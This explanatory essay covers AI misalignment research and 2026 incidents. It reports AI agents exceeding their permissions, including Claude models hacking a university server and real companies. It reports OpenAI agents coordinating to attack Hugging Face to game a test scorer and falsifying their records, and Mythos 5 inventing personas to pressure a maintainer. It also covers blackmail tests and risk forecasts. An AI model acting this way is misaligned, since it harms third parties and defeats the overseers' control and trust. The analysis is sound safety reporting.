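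Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training as assistants. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The most awkward result was that the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to identify and suppress that behaviour. But adding such documents late in pretraining could increase misalignment, and the increase could persist after post-training. So the timing may matter as much as the content, and nobody yet has a good explanation of why.

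If the suggestion is right, screenwriters don't need to stop writing villains to make AI safer, because adding good examples did much more than removing bad ones. The good examples were also easy to add. Most of the benefit came from documents in the last tenth of pretraining, and scores on tests of general ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

The models answered questions with two options, which is very different from running a laboratory for a week, and they were too weak to work as agents. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also left out reinforcement learning. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, a known failure in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

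### Teaching Claude with better stories

Anthropic tried a similar remedy on much larger models, after pretraining. Its long document called Claude's constitution describes the values and character it wants the model to have. Its researchers used AI to write documents about the constitution, as well as fictional stories about AIs that act admirably, and trained a model to predict this text. They then gave the model a little ordinary training as an assistant and put it in the blackmail scenario. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

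Many of the stories were about difficult but everyday conversations, in which the AI character set reasonable boundaries, took criticism calmly and explained its thinking. None were about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories was responsible. The characters' good mental health may have mattered, or any stories about kind AIs might have had the same effect.

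The researchers also tried a more conventional approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. Average misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the answers in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

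The researchers then tried examples in which the AI faced no temptation, but gave thoughtful advice to a user who described an ethical dilemma. This matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This is encouraging because the model apparently applied what it had learned from giving advice to its own conduct as an agent, which is a bigger step than moving from one test-like scenario to another. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead through reinforcement learning. But that training aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment didn't test whether good character survives months of rewards for finishing difficult work.

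Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 and its successors were not trained on such scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of how they behave in other situations.

But these scores all come from one famous test. Models that scored zero on it, including Opus 4.6, were among those that openly overrode researchers in the 2026 follow-up. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action without human direction. It adds that, as of May 2026, its models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic.

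### Did the villains do it?

Newspapers and websites reported these results as Anthropic's admission that science fiction had caused the behaviour. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's belief that the behaviour came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post says more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs through science fiction.

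The experiments support the narrower claim that the tendency came largely from pretraining and that training on good examples reduces it. Neither finding identifies which text caused the tendency, because good examples can reduce it whatever text caused it.

Other kinds of text could have had the same effect. Novels, court reports and television dramas often feature people who discover a secret just as somebody is about to ruin them, and most of the blackmailers are human. A model could have learned this plot without reading about robots. A useful experiment would replace the AI with a human employee who can read Kyle Johnson's inbox and faces dismissal instead of shutdown, then ask the model to continue the story. If the employee turned to blackmail as often as the AI did, stories about evil robots would seem much less likely to be the cause.

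Even if writing about AI is to blame, fiction may be the smaller influence. The text that Tice and colleagues filtered out also included technical work on AI safety, which describes deception and power-seeking in far more practical detail than *The Terminator* does. Argon worried about appearing in a research paper, not a film. Safety researchers would then share responsibility with fiction writers, though they can hardly warn developers about a danger without describing it. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would remove only the stories about hostile AI from a large model's pretraining text and leave everything else in.

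Stories probably have some influence, since models learn from all their training text and the character's name changes how they behave. The size of that influence is unknown, but the small effect of adding bad examples suggests it may be modest. Post-training and a small share of better text can apparently outweigh much of it.

The earlier argument against the human power plant in *The Matrix* assumed that machines would act only if they had something to gain, but a system imitating a character wouldn't need such a reason. Still, the imitation in these experiments amounts to a threatening email or a spoiled training run, which a model can complete in a few steps. Keeping billions of people in pods would mean sticking for generations to a pointless plan that used a great deal of resources, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a model would keep up a role for that long when it conflicted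 with all its other goals.

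## Incidents in which AI agents overstepped their instructions

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had broken into a university's server to finish a calculation. The company had given the model a scientific analysis to do, according to a Japanese trade report, ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The model tried an analysis tool on the university's public website, but the tool returned an error. The model then found a flaw that let it run its own commands on the server and did the calculation there, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

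Nobody had asked the model to attack anything. When the approved route failed, it used a stranger's computer without permission instead of reporting that it was stuck. Minsky's imaginary theorem-prover similarly takes over a whole planet's resources. The incident resembles only the first step of that scenario, though, since neither account of the incident mentions any use of the server beyond the calculation.

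Anthropic calls this behaviour persistence and also found milder cases. An unreleased model filed a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Mythos 5 twice gained access to public data that normally costs money, once while doing ordinary work for an Anthropic researcher, outside any test.

A false police tip from the same disclosure seems to have had a different cause. Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, work through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia but described no suspect. The model submitted a tip on 18 July, which the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

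The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. If so, it didn't recognize that the form was real and that a detective might read it. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

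Persistence and confusion about what is real also explain much of what happened in the more serious incidents of that summer.

### Twelve hundred agents and a test score

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to improve their marks in a test. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, spend six days examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account.

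The test, ExploitGym, is a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, each in its own sandbox and supposedly cut off from the rest.

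On 8 July one agent worked out that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal store of software packages, and it found a way to leave messages there asking for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

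The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days trying to get past it and attacked another company in the attempt.

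The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One agent with a large computing budget sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents agreed on ways to reserve shared files and veto one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

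Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly run out of budget and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their runs but would reveal something about the scorer. One agent received permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Another concluded "Sacrifice rational" even though it had plenty of budget left.

Agents also learned to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain at least one false entry, though all those the investigators found were small, obvious attempts. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, and only rarely about deceiving people.

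This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for private data that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials left exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the agents established on the message board at the time joined the attack.

The investigators used AI to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

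| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only one agent that refused outright. It saw that another agent had uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious, and did not take part. Other agents were inconsistent in what they objected to. When one asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the email as manipulation, although it was itself probably taking part in the break-in.

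So the agents had some scruples, but they rarely acted on them when faced with a hard task and the example of several hundred other agents. No agent alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

The numbers of agents and messages are reliable because the investigators had the messages. The agents' motives are less certain, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them, and noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine and removed some confidential details.

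### Eleven days

OpenAI had already had a warning. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package store, and on 4 July they used the store so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and wiped the store and an earlier message board. It approved new tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, it made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, 11 days after the first message on the main board. OpenAI announced its involvement two days later. The attack had faded well before then, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why they stopped. It appears to have been luck, and nobody knows how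 much further the agents would have got otherwise.

This was not the first such board. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that outside researchers later found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had left on an obscure German wiki, beginning in May. Some of the agents had posed as a site administrator.

### When the model thinks it is an exercise

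OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth, from January. In each case the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had to find a flag, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left internet access open.

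In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

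Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real.

At first Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up, because the models had acted on false information they were given. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic reports in a longer assessment that it replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding run were much more likely to recognise a real system.

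Anthropic now describes two faults: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The replays are better evidence than anything the model wrote, because they show that its stated belief had little effect on its actions. They also undermined the most hopeful finding from July, that the research model had decided to stop its attack. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model usually kept attacking, so its original decision may have been a fluke.

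AISI, the British institute behind the sabotage tests, also had an incident that month. It had deliberately given agents open internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. The project's maintainer refused the code, although Mythos 5 invented several people to press for it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody challenged it.

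In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

A belief that everything was simulated doesn't explain the attack either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI later replayed the attack and repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might do harm, and went ahead. In the package case, clear proof that the situation was real had stopped the same model, so the belief mattered there but apparently not here.

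### How often this happens

The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two figures differ by a factor of about 5,000, but they count different things under different conditions, and neither is the rate at which agents misbehave. Anthropic searched runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the six it counted all ended in a break-in at a real organisation. AISI also counted failed attempts. Its agents had an open internet connection and a hard task, and their filters against hacking were off. One agent also influenced later ones by leaving accounts and instructions online, which they found and used.

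Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which took place with reduced safeguards. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would see. They are more relevant to research inside AI companies, where staff use models before release and sometimes without the usual filters. In the university and police cases, unlike these three, no one had told the models to hack.

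The public record is also selective. Companies found and described most of the incidents themselves, and they may be quicker to publish cases that make them look candid than careless. Many other cases may have gone unnoticed. The two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. It has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether similar incidents happened at companies that haven't looked.

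### Bad security, recklessness or a taste for power?

Human carelessness explains much of what happened. People set impossible tasks, left connections open and credentials exposed, and failed to watch tests that ran for days. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) calls the phrase "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and it does suggest a rebellion, which nobody has observed.

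But carelessness doesn't explain why some models were more likely than others to take the opportunity it created. Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project with four models, starting each from the same point in the record. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for the other three. All four faced the same situation, so the difference must come from the models. In another of Anthropic's reconstructions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the company's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

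Most of the investigators think the agents were recklessly pursuing the tasks they had been given. AISI says its agent deceived people to solve the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. METR had reached a similar view before any of this became public, after studying the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

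The research model's training offers a fairly simple explanation for the Hugging Face attack. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, reports that OpenAI had been training the model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a problem seemed impossible, with unsolved mathematical conjectures in mind. Copies of the model did both when they faced tasks that really were impossible. Such training would also explain the sacrifices, which make no sense if each agent cared only about its own score. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion at OpenAI but had no mandate to examine the training.

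Others see the incident as an early sign of something worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears it may be the last warning. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

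The two readings are compatible, since an agent can seek power and recklessly chase a test score at the same time. The instrumental argument doesn't require a machine to value power for its own sake, and the July agents fit the argument rather well. Their tasks were hopeless, which is when a single-minded system has most reason to defy people, and two-thirds of the sample sought infrastructure or credentials in general, not only those they had a definite use for.

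How far such an agent would go remains in dispute. The July agents showed little interest in lasting control. Several accepted the end of their own runs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them believed they could no longer pass and so had little to protect. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere in the first three of its incidents. None of the agents in these cases tried to rule anybody. The closest was the agent that, to get a flag, invented a crowd of people to press a maintainer to approve some code.

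METR also judged in May that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It thought they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. The July events are consistent with both judgements. Hundreds of agents worked together for days while nobody was watching them, and the remaining agents lost their access to Hugging Face once its staff acted.

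The episode most relevant to a takeover came later. According to CBS News, OpenAI's technical report says that agents also gave themselves higher privileges in software that OpenAI hosted and attacked the company's internal networks more than once. METR and Redwood's investigators did not examine this because the worst of it happened after 13 July, the end of the period OpenAI had set for them. As of September 2026, no outside group had published an assessment of how it happened or of the agents' goals.

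## What experts and forecasters estimate

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe run from almost zero to near certainty, and hardly any are about subjugation. Most surveys ask about extinction, either alone or together with permanent disempowerment. When a survey combines the two, someone who expects humanity to die out and someone who expects it to be kept in pods, as in The Matrix, would give the same answer.

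### What AI researchers answered

The most quoted figures come from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The main question had three versions, and no respondent saw more than one. The first asked how likely it was that advances in AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it disempowered in a comparably lasting and serious way. The second named a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a time limit to the first version's wording.

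| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The second row's probability is higher than the first's, which can't be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake when they rated an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break together as more likely than a diplomatic break alone, because the invasion gave them a reason for the break.

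Wording had even larger effects elsewhere. In the researchers' combined forecast, the chance that machines could outdo people at every task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that they could do so at every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

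Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already expect doom. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%. The answers were therefore fairly stable, but all four wordings mention extinction, so this doesn't answer Dietterich's objection. Frightened researchers may also have been keener to respond, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the 2025 journal version that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring.

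The same researchers rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, "take actions to attain power". Many of them evidently doubted that AI systems would seek power more than they doubted the systems' abilities. They worried more about how people would use AI, and 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

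### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at prediction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together experts on AI, nuclear war and pandemics with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

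To find the source of the disagreement about AI, the organisers then recruited 11 people who were worried about it and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks in spring 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their forecasts changed little. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

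Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap is wider than it would be among experts picked at random.

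The two groups were much closer on a broader question, giving 40% and 30% chances that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. Even this question might not cover a scenario like *The Matrix*, where most captives believe they are leading ordinary lives and might report being fairly content.

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This question comes about as close to subjugation as any in these surveys, because it concerns control rather than deaths. But respondents gave dates, not probabilities, and a peaceful handover that people welcomed would also count as displacement.

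### A survey from 2026

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

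| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures exclude a takeover that left everyone alive, so they don't measure the risk of subjugation by machines. The panel did forecast domination by people. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. The survey closed on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect that summer's incidents.

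Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked as on when. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people a version of the AI Impacts question at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate was 50% before the talk and 70% after it, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

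The 20-point jump in the median also makes the change in people's answers look bigger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. About 61% didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only six points.

### Six premises and 5%

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows the reasoning that a single number would hide. It splits one route to catastrophe, a version of the argument from instrumental goals, into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

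1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
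5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%.

Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would double the result, to 10.3%. If people were better at correcting the problem, so that premise 5 fell to 10%, the result would be 1.3%. Someone who gave every premise 80% would get 26%, and someone who gave every premise 50% would get 1.6%. The Alignment Newsletter reports that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tried the exercise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later revised to about 4%. Shah was more hopeful than Carlsmith about possible remedies.

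The first five premises together have a probability of 5.4%, which is Carlsmith's estimate for permanent disempowerment by this route, whether or not people survive it. Subjugation can only be part of that, and it may be a small part if a system that had seized power would usually have no use for captives, as the weakness of the motives in *The Matrix* suggests. If one in ten of these outcomes left people alive under machine control, the probability of subjugation would be about 0.5%. The one in ten is a guess, since no survey has collected estimates of it.

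Some critics think Carlsmith's method leads to low estimates. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires many steps, when lasting safety may require many steps too. For example, safety might require developers to solve alignment, every developer to use the solution, and governments to prevent later mistakes. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of safety is only 51%.

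Neither multiplication is wrong, but people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 0% or 100%, so whichever outcome has the longer list of steps tends to look unlikely. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which one of his premises is false, such as gradual disempowerment by obedient systems.

### What people said in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. But he also said at a conference in August 2026 that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years, according to Egan in CNN's *Godfather of AI*. On the same panel, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the company World Labs, objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering" but didn't offer a lower number. She called AI a powerful, double-edged tool that does harm if people use it badly, and also considered "total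 utopian talk" unhelpful.

A month later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon put the probability at about 10%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly agreed, according to The Irish Times.

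That figure is far more alarming than Hinton's because it covers only about four years. It is also ten times the 1% that the median expert in the 2026 survey gave for 2030 with rapid progress, even though the survey's question required only a tenth of humanity to die.

Lists of such figures are less informative than they look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. It puts Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, whereas *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50%.

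The Irish Times columnist who described Coxon's resignation thinks such talk feeds the hype by implying that a product that could end the world must also be worth investing in. That may explain why some executives are comfortable with it, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon, who has just given up a job at Anthropic. Hinton says companies investing in AI have the opposite incentive, to claim it won't go rogue. These motives are a reason to look at the arguments, but they don't show whether 10% is too high or too low.

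Expertise doesn't settle the matter either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. The arguments may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have spent more time on the subject.

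### Who has been right so far

Most forecasters have fairly clearly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents produced their computer-checked proof on one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

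Results from the 2022 tournament support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results give little reason to think the more worried group is right about catastrophe.

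This is to be expected, because progress bears mainly on ability, the subject of Carlsmith's first premise. Someone who is now certain of that premise and accepts his other five probabilities would get a total of 7.9% instead of 5.1%. Faster progress might also make other premises more likely by leaving less time to fix problems. The 2026 panel's estimates are likewise five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But most of the disagreement is about what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a mathematics score is little evidence about either.

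In 2016 Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. By his count there are now around 100 approved AI systems for reading scans, yet radiologists still have jobs. In an interview quoted by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a strongly partisan article, Hinton says that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had pictured radiologists as being like a former student who disliked people and did nothing but interpret images. His knowledge of what the software could do was little help in predicting what would happen in hospitals. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, draws the same distinction between predicting that AI will improve quickly, which proved correct, and predicting that it will transform the world.

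Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the view that the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". But according to Todd, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's successes in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

The numbers are good evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among people who build AI, and that the experts have not agreed on its size even to within a factor of ten. They are poor evidence for choosing 10% over 2%, and time will correct them only slowly. Suppose someone is evenly split between Coxon's 10% by the end of the decade and a sceptic's 0.1%. If the decade ends without a catastrophe, which Coxon also thought 90% likely, the weight on Coxon's figure should fall only from 50% to

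0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47,

or 47%.

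## What developers and laws offer as assurance

To earn trust in a particular system, a developer has to offer something more specific than a forecast. It can promise little about the system's ability, because that is what it sells, so its assurances are mostly about motive and opportunity. Nearly all of these assurances are voluntary, and the company that gives one usually checks it too.

### Training in values

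Anthropic's constitution for Claude offers assurance about the model's motives. Anthropic hopes that a model with good values will behave well even in situations nobody foresaw. Microsoft's draft code for its own models puts more weight on obedience. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

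The rule about failing addresses a common fault in the incidents of 2026. The rule would have required the Claude model that broke into a university's server to finish a calculation to report that it was stuck instead. But Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027, so there are no results to judge it by.

A model that acts on its own values might override people because it thinks it knows better, like the robots in "With Folded Hands". Putting human control first makes a model easier to stop, but it doesn't protect people if the human in control is, for example, a chief executive who wants a bleeding employee's messages deleted.

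Neither document is evidence that training will produce the behaviour it describes. By May 2026 Anthropic had trained its models to stop blackmailing in tests, but two months later Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Outsiders also have little to measure progress against. Anthropic's public roadmap of its main safety goals contains no goal for alignment, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong.

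### Tests and risk reports

Developers test a model's abilities to decide how much protection it needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical in hacking, and gave this as one reason for slowing down.

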